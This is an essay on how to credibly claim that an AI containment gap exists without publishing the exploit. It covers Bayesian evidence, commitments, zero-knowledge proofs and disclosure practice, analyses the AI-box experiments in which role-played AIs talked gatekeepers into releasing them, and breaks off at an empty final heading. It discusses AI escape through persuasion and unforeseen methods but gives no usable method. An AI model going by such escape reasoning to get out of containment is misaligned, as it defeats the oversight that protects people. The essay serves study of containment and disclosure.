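# Showing that a containment gap exists without revealing the exploit

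## What it means to claim a gap without showing the way through

A containment gap is a flaw in a barrier that could let out whatever the barrier is meant to hold. For an AI system, the barrier may consist of an isolated computer, blocked network connections, restricted permissions and people who approve each request. Developers rely on the barrier when they test a model whose behaviour they do not yet trust. Sometimes somebody finds a gap and wants others to know it exists without teaching them how to use it.

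Suppose a researcher finds a sequence of actions that a company's newest model could use to reach the open internet from its test environment. The company describes the environment as secure, and other companies have copied its design. If the researcher publishes the sequence, every company using the design learns that it needs repair, but anyone who wants to get a model out learns how, and the sequence may end up in the training data for later models. If she says only that she knows a way out, nobody can do much with the claim, and outsiders have little reason to believe it.

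Her statement is an existence claim, which asserts that a gap or an exploit exists without giving the method. The exploit is the specific method for using the gap. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021), a notice from the US Defense Department's research agency, describes the same dilemma in ordinary software. Publishing a flaw may push the maker to act, but it may also bring a lawsuit, and it lets attackers use the flaw before a fix exists. Reporting it privately is ethically sound, but software makers often ignore the report.

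### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who announces a way out of containment is usually making four claims: that a gap exists, that they know what it is, that the exploit works in practice on the real system, and that someone could plausibly use it and harm would result. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

The easiest of these claims to believe is that some gap exists. Willis (2025), writing for Google Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, calls it accepted fact that any moderately complex system has vulnerabilities. A reader who agrees already thinks that nearly every AI test environment has a hole somewhere, so they learn almost nothing from hearing that this one does. They learn more from hearing that a particular person has found it.

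Knowing that a gap exists does not establish that an exploit for it works. The exploit may depend on a setting that no operator uses, or fail once monitoring is switched on. Even a working exploit may lead only into another contained environment. In disputes over withheld flaws, people often confuse whether a flaw matters with whether it exists. When a company replies that its customers face no risk, for example, the public takes this as a denial that the flaw exists.

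### A counterexample nobody can see

"This box is secure" is a universal statement. It means that no sequence of actions gets the AI out, so a single sequence that works refutes it, even if thousands of others have failed. It doesn't matter whether an anonymous stranger or a famous laboratory found the exploit. The company can narrow the claim, for example to security against anyone without physical access. A counterexample must then fall within those terms, but one is still enough.

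When a claimant withholds the exploit, readers can't run it to confirm that the gap exists. They have only the claimant's word that there is a counterexample to the containment claim, so they have to rely mostly on the claimant's reputation, which wouldn't matter if they could run the exploit themselves.

Claiming a gap without showing the way through can look like giving a non-constructive proof in mathematics, which establishes that something exists without producing it. A constructive proof exhibits the object or gives a method for finding it. One non-constructive proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives exactly 2, which provides an example instead. The proof doesn't establish which of the two cases holds.

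The researcher has a constructive proof that a gap exists but withholds the exploit, which is the part that proves it. From outside, this looks like a non-constructive proof, but a non-constructive proof shows every step, so any competent reader can check it and become as sure as its author. The counterpart here would be a general argument that complex barriers always have gaps. Anyone could examine that argument, but it would support only the claim that a gap exists, not that any particular person knows of one.

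So the reader has only the claimant's testimony, and philosophers disagree about when testimony alone justifies belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to think the speaker reliable, while their opponents hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have grounds for doubt. This disagreement probably makes little difference for claims that an exploit exists. Someone who announces a secret exploit may gain attention, money or a contract whether or not it is real. That incentive is a ground for doubt, so both camps would want other evidence for the claim.

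Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, lists five things a layperson can use to judge expert claims they cannot check: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence such as credentials, their interests, and their track records. Withholding the exploit removes most of the arguments. The other four remain, and their value as evidence can partly be calculated.

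### How far an announcement should move belief

The odds form of Bayes' rule, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* sets out for weighing evidence, is short:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

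Suppose a researcher announces that she has a working way out of containment, and a reader gave this a probability of 20% beforehand, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a researcher in her position would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false, where the 0.3 covers honest mistakes, exaggeration and bluff. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses the same figures for a medical test that detects 90% of the sick and also comes back positive for 30% of the healthy.

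The announcement has more than doubled the reader's confidence, but the claim is still more likely false than true. Making false announcements rarer would raise that confidence much more than making honest finders more likely to speak up. If the probability that someone who has found a gap announces it rose from 0.9 to 1, the reader's confidence would be 45%. If instead the probability that someone who hasn't found one claims to have done so fell from 0.3 to 0.05, it would be 82%.

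This is why interests matter. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That difference could have arisen without anyone lying. But conclusions that would have been favourable almost regardless of the facts are weak evidence. The same is true of alarming announcements from a firm that sells protection against the threat it announces.

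Suppose a verifier now examines the withheld details and confirms the claim. If a careful verifier would confirm a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.04, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds rise from 3:4 to 60:4, or 15:1, and the reader's belief rises to about 94%.

All of that gain depends on the verifier having checked. Once a first witness has made a claim, the weight of a second witness's confirmation is the probability that she would confirm if the claim is true, divided by the probability that she would confirm if it is false. Goldman shows that if these probabilities are equal, her confirmation adds nothing, and he calls such a witness a non-discriminating reflector. A hundred people who merely repeat one source therefore add no evidence beyond the source's own. Even a witness who backs the first only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the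 same whether the first is right or wrong.

In practice, a reader rarely knows whether a verifier checked the announcer's claim herself. The table gives the reader's final belief when there is some chance that the verifier repeated the claim without checking it, and so would have confirmed it whether or not it was true.

| Chance that the verifier only repeats | Likelihood ratio of the confirmation | Reader's belief afterwards |
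|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 94% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 82% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 56% |
| 100% | 1 | 43% |

Even a one-in-ten suspicion that the verifier is just echoing the announcer's claim reduces the likelihood ratio by more than two thirds. A careful verifier so rarely confirms a false claim that occasional echoing accounts for most of the false confirmations. Goldman argues that a second opinion can add evidence if the witness reaches the conclusion by a separate route, or examines the first witness's reasons for objections that would have defeated them. For an exploit, that means running it on a system the verifier has set up herself, or reading the full write-up and looking for reasons it would fail, rather than watching a video the announcer supplied.

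### Ways of proving without telling

An outcome demonstration shows the result of an exploit and hides how the exploit produced it. For example, the company might place a random number where only someone who had broken the containment could read it, and the researcher might read it out the next morning. Lay people can judge this sort of evidence. In Goldman's example, an untrained person cannot say what would mend an air-conditioning system but can see that it is running again. A good demonstration supports the claim that something works in practice, but it does not establish what, since a bribed employee or a leaked password would produce the same number. A demonstration on the claimant's own equipment is therefore worth far less than one on a target that a sceptic prepared. A demonstration also shows others which system was broken and how quickly. This tells them where to look and so raises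 the chance of independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the withheld method without being told it.

A trusted verifier is a third party who sees the withheld details and reports publicly whether the claim holds. The verifier can in principle assess all four claims, though experts who vouch that a flaw is real may not have judged how much it matters. For everyone else the report is still testimony, but it is stronger evidence if the verifier is competent, independent and free to reject the claim. The drawback is that one more person learns the withheld details.

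Under escrow, the claimant gives the details to a third party, who releases them only under stated conditions, such as a set date, the arrival of a fix, or a request from someone with a legitimate need. This shows that the third party holds something, and it preserves the details if the claimant loses interest or comes under pressure. Unless the third party also reads and tests the material, escrow does not show that the exploit works, or even that the material describes one.

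A commitment needs no third party. The claimant writes the exploit down as a text m, picks a long random string r, and publishes

c = H(r, m)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length and that nobody knows how to run backwards. When the time comes she reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c and compare. Two properties make this useful. The commitment is hiding if c gives away nothing about m, and the random string is there for that purpose: without it, an attacker who suspected one of a thousand possible texts could hash all thousand and see which matched. It is binding if the claimant cannot find a different text that gives the same c, so that she cannot change her story afterwards.

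When a claimant opens a commitment, she proves that she had that exact text by the time c appeared, which settles disputes over who knew what and when. Until then the commitment proves almost nothing, because the hash of a working exploit looks like the hash of any other text. Publishing a commitment does expose the claimant to embarrassment later, which may discourage some bluffers. But a dishonest claimant can publish many commitments and open only the one that turns out well, so readers need to know how many she published.

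### Zero-knowledge proofs

Evidence that convinces now and never reveals the method would be better. The idea dates from a 1985 conference paper, and *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) presents it in full. The 1989 paper starts from the observation that an ordinary proof contains more than the fact it proves. For example, to prove that a network has a route passing through every point once, one shows the route, so the reader learns the route too. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

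In their setting, a prover and a verifier exchange messages, and the verifier tosses coins that the prover cannot see. The proof must meet three conditions. Completeness means that if the statement is true, an honest prover will almost certainly convince the verifier. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing her, whatever its strategy; she has to trust only her own coins. Zero knowledge means that, given only that the statement is true, she could have produced by herself everything she sees in the exchange, or something she could not distinguish from it.

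One of their examples shows why the last condition needs separate attention. The prover wants to show that a number y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no whole number's square leaves the same remainder as y on division by x. The verifier sends a list of n numbers, choosing each by a secret coin toss to be either a random square or a random square multiplied by y, and the prover says which are which. If y were a square, the two sorts would look the same and the prover could only guess, with one chance in 2ⁿ of getting them all right, so the test is sound. But a dishonest verifier can include a number she chose herself, such as 42, and learn from the answer whether it is a square, which she may have been unable to compute. Goldwasser and colleagues needed a more elaborate exchange to prevent this.

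Quisquater, Guillou and Berson's *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* illustrates the idea with a story. A cave forks into two passages, whose far ends are joined by a secret door that opens to magic words. Mick Ali, who knows the words, walks into one of the passages while a reporter waits outside. The reporter then comes to the fork, tosses a coin and calls out the side on which Mick must emerge. Mick can always obey, but someone who didn't know the words would be on the wrong side half the time. They repeat the scene forty times, and a bluffer would get through all forty about once in a trillion attempts. In the earlier arithmetic, each success has a likelihood ratio of 2, so ten would raise a reporter's confidence that Mick knows the words from 20% to over 99%.

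The story's sequel bears more directly on public claims. A rival network films an actor who does not know the words, throws away the scenes that go wrong, and broadcasts forty successes. A court cannot tell the two tapes apart. Quisquater and colleagues conclude that the genuine tape reveals nothing about the secret, since a man without the secret could have made one just like it, and that for the same reason the first reporter cannot use his tape to convince anyone else. He knows that he tossed the coins fairly, but his viewers have only his word for it, as they would with any other verifier. Later constructions avoid this problem by replacing the conversation with a single published message that anyone can check, but they require further technical assumptions.

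A zero-knowledge proof can show both that the gap exists and that the speaker knows of it. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes such a proof as highly convincing evidence, short of certainty, that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP statements are those whose proofs a computer can check quickly. One example is "Some input of at most this length drives this program into that forbidden state within a million steps", where the input is the exploit. Research teams have since built such proofs for real programs.

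A zero-knowledge proof that a gap exists is limited by the statement it proves. That statement concerns a mathematical description of a system, and SC Media's *DARPA moves forward in quest for zero-knowledge proofs for vulnerability disclosure* raises the question of how accurately any such description matches the real system. Whether the flaw matters is not a mathematical question. The method also can't cover many ways of escaping containment, because no one knows how to write "a tired employee would agree to open the door" as a condition on a program's input. Goldwasser and colleagues meant their proofs to replace a party whom both sides trust, but such a party is still needed when nobody can state the claim formally.

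### Coordinated disclosure, and what other fields can teach

In software security, these instruments are used within a wider practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it and publishes the details later, usually by an agreed date. Until then, the people who know about the flaw observe an embargo, an agreement not to publish. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated disclosures this way since 1988, and its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) includes finders, vendors, coordinators and the operators who install the fixes among the participants. Project Zero attaches a deadline to each of its reports. If users can get a fix within 90 days, the report becomes public 30 days after the fix appeared, and otherwise on the ninetieth day (Google Project Zero, 2019). The rule works partly like escrow, but the finder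 keeps the details and has only made a public commitment to release them.

Since July 2025 the team has also begun each embargo by announcing that a flaw exists, naming only the vendor, the product, the date and the deadline within about a week of reporting it. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 flaws still within their deadlines and six past them. The entries contain no evidence, but a reader has good reason to believe them because the same page lists more than fifty earlier reports from 2026 that are now closed, nearly all with the date of the fix. Goldman thinks this kind of track record may be a layperson's best guide. He compares it to an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, which laypeople can check on the day even though they couldn't have made it themselves.

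CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers an advantage for as long as the problem lasts. Willis replies that the new notices are "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and leave out anything that would materially help someone find the flaw. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, said he had mixed feelings about the policy in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). How much a product's name reveals about the flaw presumably depends on the product's size and how easily someone can search it.

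Cases from outside AI are informative because their embargoes tend to end, and anyone with the skill can then compare the details with what the vouching experts said. AI has a shorter record, and the details behind some of its best-known claims are still secret. These include the AI-box games, whose players kept their transcripts private. The calculation for updating beliefs is the same in AI, since a likelihood ratio does not depend on what is behind the barrier.

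The arrangements for repair apply less well to AI. Coordinated disclosure depends on a vendor who can fix the flaw, and CERT/CC doubts that AI always has one. It once issued a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, is vulnerable to inputs designed to fool it. It then had to work out whom to tell. The method's inventors could not fix the systems already in use, and nobody had a list of the developers who had built on it. An embargo on such a flaw has no natural end, so a claim made under it that the flaw exists could remain testimony permanently.

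## The AI-box experiments and their sealed transcripts

The best-known claim that a confined AI has a way out is that it could persuade the people guarding it. In the early 2000s, people who expected AI to surpass humans often proposed keeping it on an isolated computer, with one text channel to its programmers, until it convinced them it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought such an AI would talk someone into letting it out. Others usually replied that a person can always refuse.

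Yudkowsky (2002) reported in *AI-Box Experiments*, a July post to the mailing list SL4, that he had tested this answer twice. Each time he played a confined AI, and someone who doubted him played the gatekeeper, who decided whether to let the AI out. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players kept the conversations secret, and people have argued ever since about what the two results are worth as evidence.

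### The rules

Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, summarises the rules. The players communicate only by text, for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can decide beforehand never to give in, and can refuse by any means, including ignoring a good argument or stepping out of character. But the gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up. The AI player may lie, make threats within the story and promise anything a superhuman AI might provide. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player says "here it is", and both treat the cure as real. The rules forbid real bribes and threats. The release has to be deliberate, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum, which was $10 for the first game and $20 for the second.

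After a game, the players announce only who won, unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky wrote down the rules only after the first two games, based on his experience with them, so those games may have followed slightly different rules.

The rules heavily favour the gatekeeper because Yudkowsky wanted to settle a dispute, and an even contest would not have settled it. His opponents had said that even a vastly superior mind could not persuade them to let it out, so an ordinary man would prove them wrong if he could persuade them in one evening.

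### Two wins, then one in three

Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same in July. McFadzean knew about the first result but thought it proved nothing about himself.

A subscriber to the list asked what would stop the AI player from lying about the outcome. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that the gatekeeper has to send the message announcing the release, and that without it the AI player hasn't won. This is sensible because the outcome demonstration then comes from the gatekeeper, who admits by sending it that he lost a bet and was wrong about himself. Few people would falsely admit that without a reason. But a gatekeeper who had come to think that the public underrates the dangers of AI might have a reason, and the $10 at stake would not stop him from lying.

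Hal Finney (2002), a cryptographer on the list, suggested in the same thread improving the game by having other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, asking among other things why he wants to keep the AI in. Finney thought readers who had seen how committed the gatekeeper was would be more impressed if he then changed his mind. Yudkowsky found this very interesting and said he would suggest it next time, but he mentions no such questioning in his account of his later games.

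He gave that account in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, a 2008 essay on the forum LessWrong. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could talk them into releasing the AI. He thought they were more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, then played three games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

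The gatekeeper who lost the first of these games later commented on it on LessWrong. This player had gone in intending to be indifferent to the money and wanting to see Yudkowsky's methods. The player thought Yudkowsky had become overconfident and doubted he could beat anyone with a serious motive outside the game, such as money or status. The result is more believable because an accomplice would be unlikely to volunteer this criticism, but less impressive because the player had little motive to win.

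Low stakes can be defended, though, because a large bet makes the experiment partly a test of how much the gatekeeper wants to keep the money. A real gatekeeper whom the AI had persuaded would want to release it, but a gatekeeper in the experiment with $5,000 at risk has a reason to refuse even after being persuaded.

### How much five games establish

If Russell's release of the AI was genuine, that one win refutes the claim that no human could talk a determined gatekeeper into opening the box. But Russell knew that he was talking to a man and that typing a sentence would harm nobody, so his release does not refute someone who says, "I would never free an AI that I believed might kill people." Datawitch replies that the AI player is also limited in ways a real AI wouldn't be: human intelligence, two hours, and no way out except the gatekeeper's consent. Both differences are real, and nobody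 knows how to weigh them against each other.

We can learn even less from the games about how often persuasion works. Yudkowsky won three of five, or 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 95%. If his true chance of winning were 15%, he would still win at least three of five games about one time in forty, and if it were 95%, he would win three or fewer about as rarely. The interval is also valid only if the gatekeepers were a random sample, but they were volunteers who had heard of Yudkowsky and wanted to play him. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a trained security officer who had never heard of the experiment would respond.

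The experiments also do not show that higher stakes make people harder to persuade. Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums and only one of the three played for large sums, but if the stakes had made no difference, there would still have been a 3/10 chance that his three wins included both small-sum games.

Even the bottom of the interval, a 15% chance of getting out in each conversation, is a problem for anyone designing a box. If the chances are independent, the AI's chance of getting out within five conversations is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a technical paper on confining advanced AI, cites Yudkowsky's result and its replications, and concludes that beyond some level of intelligence an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations at all. That advice makes sense to anyone who thinks the success rate isn't negligible, even if they don't know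 what it is.

### Later players

The most discussed replication came in 2013 from a LessWrong member called Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage won one game as gatekeeper, by keeping another player in the box, and one as the AI, by persuading a player called SoundLogic to let it out. SoundLogic had been curious to play because they couldn't imagine what kind of argument might work. By the end of the year Tuxedage had three wins and three losses, including the win as gatekeeper, so the record as the AI was two wins in five games.

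When another reader asked whether the decision still seemed right, SoundLogic said no after a fair bit of thought, and described the release as the result of a phase that had lasted quite a while. The persuasion wearing off makes little difference for containment, because a gatekeeper who regrets a real release can't undo it.

Tuxedage had a financial interest in giving testimony that made him or her look formidable, having charged $300 a game after the wins and another $450 for winning. Tuxedage also changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to read and consider what the AI player wrote and could not browse the web during the game. These changes removed some of the easiest ways to hold out.

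pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, described a win under the new rules and published the log with the gatekeeper's consent. Part of it had gone missing when the gatekeeper's computer restarted, and the two players reconstructed that part from memory. The winning approach was, in general terms, an appeal to compassion. Before the game the gatekeeper, Tarwedge, put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0%. He gave a real AI confined to answering questions a 25% chance of beating him, and an 80% chance against an average person. Afterwards those last two figures were 90% and 100%. His estimate that somebody would build a general AI this century also rose, from 30% to 50%, although losing a role-playing game is no evidence about that. Some of the change in the other answers may have been mood as well.

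Datawitch played against a housemate called Ra in 2024. Datawitch had thought losing was impossible but gave in after about four hours. The players staked no money and did not announce the game publicly in advance.

| Year | AI player | Gatekeeper | Result | What outsiders can go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Released | The players' posts to the mailing list |
| 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Released | The players' posts to the mailing list |
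| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three people, for high stakes | One release, two refusals | Yudkowsky's essay and a comment by the gatekeeper who lost |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Released | Both players' comments and a reader of the log |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Four others | One release, three refusals | Mainly the players' reports |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Released | The published log and a reviewer's verdict |
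| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | Released | The gatekeeper's account |

The table probably overstates how often AI players win, because a gatekeeper who refuses for two hours has little to write about. Some AI players do report defeats. The player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. But under Datawitch's post, one commenter mentioned having won as gatekeeper and wondered how many such "predictable" results go unreported. Another recalled winning easily in about 2015. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together won five of their ten games as the AI. If similar players had also lost forty games that nobody wrote up, the AI's overall win rate would be 10%.

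Two people in the same discussion offered to act as gatekeepers and stake at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. At those odds, an AI player breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning. A public offer of that size also shows before the game how firmly the gatekeeper means to refuse, which is what Finney wanted his questioning to show.

Language models have made it possible to run such games in bulk and publish everything. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes one in which models play both a contained AI and its guard. But models that imitate people may be poor substitutes for them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) illustrates the problem with the Asch experiment, a classic study of conformity in which subjects answer a question after hearing other people answer it wrongly. A model that goes along with the wrong answer may be susceptible to pressure,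 or it may have recognised the experiment and reproduced the expected result. People have argued about the AI-box experiment online for two decades, so a model playing gatekeeper could easily have learned the expected outcome.

Better evidence now exists on whether a machine can out-argue people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that leading models persuaded people in conversation more effectively than humans who were paid to succeed. People complied less over repeated interactions, once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. Datawitch expected a real AI to benefit from wearing down a gatekeeper over eight-hour shifts, but long exposure may also help the gatekeeper, at least against an AI that proves unreliable. No one in the study had to guard an AI, so it supports Yudkowsky's general point about persuasion but doesn't measure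 how often a gatekeeper would yield.

### The case for sealing the transcripts

When a subscriber asked to see the conversations in July 2002, Yudkowsky replied that the secrecy was part of the point. He expected people who read the transcript to say that *that* wouldn't have convinced them. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He also said he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives full control of a computer.

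In the 2008 essay, he says he had no super-clever trick and "just did it the hard way", although the remark about the password, presumably half a joke, suggests a single method that works on everybody. Tuxedage doubted that any easy, universal trigger exists and thought the AI player has to find out what persuades a particular gatekeeper. If both are right, a transcript is much less dangerous than a software exploit, which works on every copy of a program. The main reason for secrecy would then be that readers would misuse the transcript to reassure themselves.

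One commenter under Tuxedage's post described the mistake as thinking that, because you can defeat one tactic, you can defeat the tactician. Suppose a transcript showed an AI player winning with a false emergency. A laboratory might train its gatekeepers to disregard emergencies, confirm that they do, and declare its text channel safe. An AI that tried something else would then face gatekeepers who were more confident than before but unprepared for its tactic. A vivid example can narrow what people guard against, whereas an argument that names no method doesn't direct their attention to a particular tactic.

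pinkgothic's log allows a small test. In the comments, one reader wrote that they would never have done what Tarwedge did, almost exactly as Yudkowsky had predicted. But the same reader found the log convincing, because somebody else would. Another still didn't believe the result but accepted, unlike with the secret games, that it seemed to be a real one. A third thought the log should move people from a low estimate to a very high one that a sane person of average intelligence would let an AI out. At a gathering in Berlin, people told pinkgothic that the approach would fail on strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. So readers did look for gatekeepers on whom the method wouldn't work, but nobody in the comments concluded that choosing such gatekeepers would make a box safe. These were mostly people already worried about AI, and a company with a product to release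 might read the log differently.

Even with the transcripts sealed, people imagined a method and dismissed it. Some guessed that Yudkowsky had threatened to destroy the world once he got out, or had offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. Yudkowsky pointed out that a sensible gatekeeper would keep refusing either. Secrecy kept skeptics from reading the actual argument and saying it wouldn't have worked on them, but they could still say he had faked the games, and some did.

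If the worry is that a published log will focus readers on one method, publishing several wins by different methods would probably do more good than publishing none. A reader who has seen four different approaches succeed with four people is less likely to think that blocking one is enough. pinkgothic also hoped that readers would build some resistance to the approach, or at least learn that they had none. pinkgothic wrote to Yudkowsky and learned that he did not oppose publishing that log.

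Datawitch gives a better reason for privacy. The conversation contained things Datawitch wouldn't want on a public forum, and it would have gone differently if the players had expected to post it. Another commenter added that a gatekeeper who expects the log to be published has a large incentive not to become known as the sucker who let the AI out. Expecting publication would therefore change the behaviour being tested. This justifies keeping intimate material from the public, but it doesn't require withholding the log from everyone.

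### What outsiders cannot check

Timwi (2011), in *About the AI-Box experiment*, suggested that the AI player might threaten the gatekeeper's real family or reputation. Anyone would rather lose a few dollars than risk that, and the result would not be evidence about a confined AI. Defenders replied that the rules forbid real-world inducements, and that Yudkowsky had said he neither bribed the other player nor otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment. Timwi answered that nothing about the chat could rationally convince someone who hadn't seen it, and another reader pointed out that even a published log could be fake. A log would still have been stronger evidence than the gatekeeper's one-line confession, though not proof, because a believable two-hour argument takes far more work to invent.

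Another suspicion is that the gatekeepers agreed to say they had released the AI, either for money or to make the public take AI more seriously. Defenders answer that different people have replicated the result, and that a conspiracy among all of them is unlikely. This is a good reply to the charge of organised fraud, but a weaker one if the gatekeepers share a motive. Repeating the game within one community does not remove that bias, because several people who each decided on their own to help a good cause would produce the same string of wins.

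Critics also argue that secrecy can hide honest mistakes. An outsider can't think of every flaw to ask the players about, and the players may not consider something a flaw when others would. In pinkgothic's game, for example, the players agreed that pinkgothic would lose if still in the box at 19:18. By pinkgothic's account, Tarwedge gave in after two hours and 32 minutes, which puts the release at about 19:20, and then remarked that he hadn't thought to check the clock. Had he looked, he could have claimed the win. The rules allow play to continue if the AI player can keep the gatekeeper talking, so the result may stand, but an announcement of the outcome alone wouldn't have revealed that inattention contributed to it as well as persuasion.

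The remaining complaint, which would apply even if every transcript were public, is that the game relies on a single gatekeeper who must stay in the conversation and cannot sleep on a decision or ask a colleague. A careful organisation would allow both and might require several people to agree. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was answering people who trusted in one person's resolve. The games are relevant to that belief, but they don't test a procedure with several gatekeepers and a compulsory delay.

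### Whether a trusted reader would have been enough

One commenter on Datawitch's post proposed that, with both players' permission, a trusted third party read the log and tell the public only a few things, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe and whether the gatekeeper had let the AI out to publicise AI safety. Yudkowsky's reasons for secrecy don't count against this, because the public would see no argument to sneer at or method to block, and only the third party would learn what the players had said in confidence.

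Players have let third parties review their games at least three times. LessWrong commenters read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games, the win against SoundLogic and a later loss to an anonymous gatekeeper, and confirmed that both followed the rules. This is some evidence, but the commenters were members of the same forum and gave only their verdicts. The review of pinkgothic's game was more informative. Alexandra Surdina, a colleague of pinkgothic's acting as a neutral third party, upheld the win but objected to part of the set-up. The players had agreed beforehand that the AI's builders were competent, and she thought this might have made the gatekeeper more willing to trust the AI, though probably not by enough to decide the game. Her willingness to find fault makes her approval more credible. However, the objections pinkgothic reports from her do not include the clock, and a trusted reader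 can pass on only what she notices and thinks worth mentioning.

In 2002 the players could have let a sceptic choose someone to read the log and decide, before the game, what she would report. She could have said whether the AI player stayed within the story and whether the gatekeeper kept resisting until he changed his mind. She could not have ruled out a threat made by telephone, and she would have had trouble telling a gatekeeper persuaded by the argument from one who wanted to help the cause. Finney's public questioning would have helped with that. Together, the two measures would probably have settled most of the argument about cheating without revealing any of the transcript. People would still disagree about whether a volunteer in a game behaves like someone guarding a real AI, because reading the transcripts can't settle that.

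## The argument that a superintelligence would find a way nobody can name

The AI-box players had transcripts that somebody could have read and checked. People more commonly claim, without any comparable record, that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human, would escape any box built for it by a method humans cannot foresee. Those who make this claim have no exploit to withhold.

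### No method, or a secret one

Someone who argues from superintelligence claims that a containment gap exists and predicts that a future AI will find it, but unlike someone with a secret exploit, they don't claim to know what the gap is. They can't use the usual methods of proving that a gap exists without revealing it, because they have no exploit to show a trusted verifier, place in escrow with a third party, or commit to by publishing a hash. Outsiders have to judge the argument itself, but they can see all of it.

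Audiences confuse the two claims because they sound alike. "There is a way out, and I can't tell you what it is" may mean that the speaker won't say or that she doesn't know. A speaker who doesn't know also has a reason to avoid examples. If she names a possible route, her listener will answer that engineers would block it, and they will end up discussing that route instead of her claim. When she declines to name one, she looks discreet. Yudkowsky has probably added to the confusion by making both kinds of claim. He sealed the transcripts of his games, and he also argues that people cannot list a superintelligence's options.

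To tell whether a speaker is withholding a method she knows or only arguing that one exists, a listener can usually ask whether she could describe it in confidence to an expert of the listener's choosing. If so, a verifier can check the method. Otherwise, she hasn't earned the deference people give to someone guarding dangerous knowledge, though her argument may still be right.

### The premises

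The argument needs four premises:

1. A superintelligence would be far better than people at finding ways to reach its goals.
2. It would have some goal that getting out would serve.
3. At least one way through the barrier exists, whether or not the builders have thought of it.
4. The AI could find a way through and use it before anyone stopped it.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second is a claim about what training produces, and people dispute it for reasons that have little to do with containment. The fact that nobody can name the method matters most to the third and fourth premises.

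Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, supports this argument with an example about cooling a house in the 11th century. People then could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know the facts that make it work. If an AI knew facts of that sort about its box, the guards could examine its escape plan and see nothing wrong with it.

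How far this worry applies depends on how many options the AI has. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich if it has too many possible strategies for people to search and they cannot easily rule out an outcome from what they know of how the domain works. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, so even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basics. Yudkowsky adds that a program playing tic-tac-toe still runs on a physical computer in a complicated world, and might have options outside the game.

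But richness is a fact about what people know. Engineers who can't rule out an escape shouldn't be sure that the AI will stay contained, but it doesn't follow that it would get out. To conclude that it would, they need further evidence, such as Willis's observation that any moderately complex system has vulnerabilities. That observation is well founded for ordinary software, but less so for a machine stripped of its network connection and most of its functions.

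### Predicting the winner without the moves

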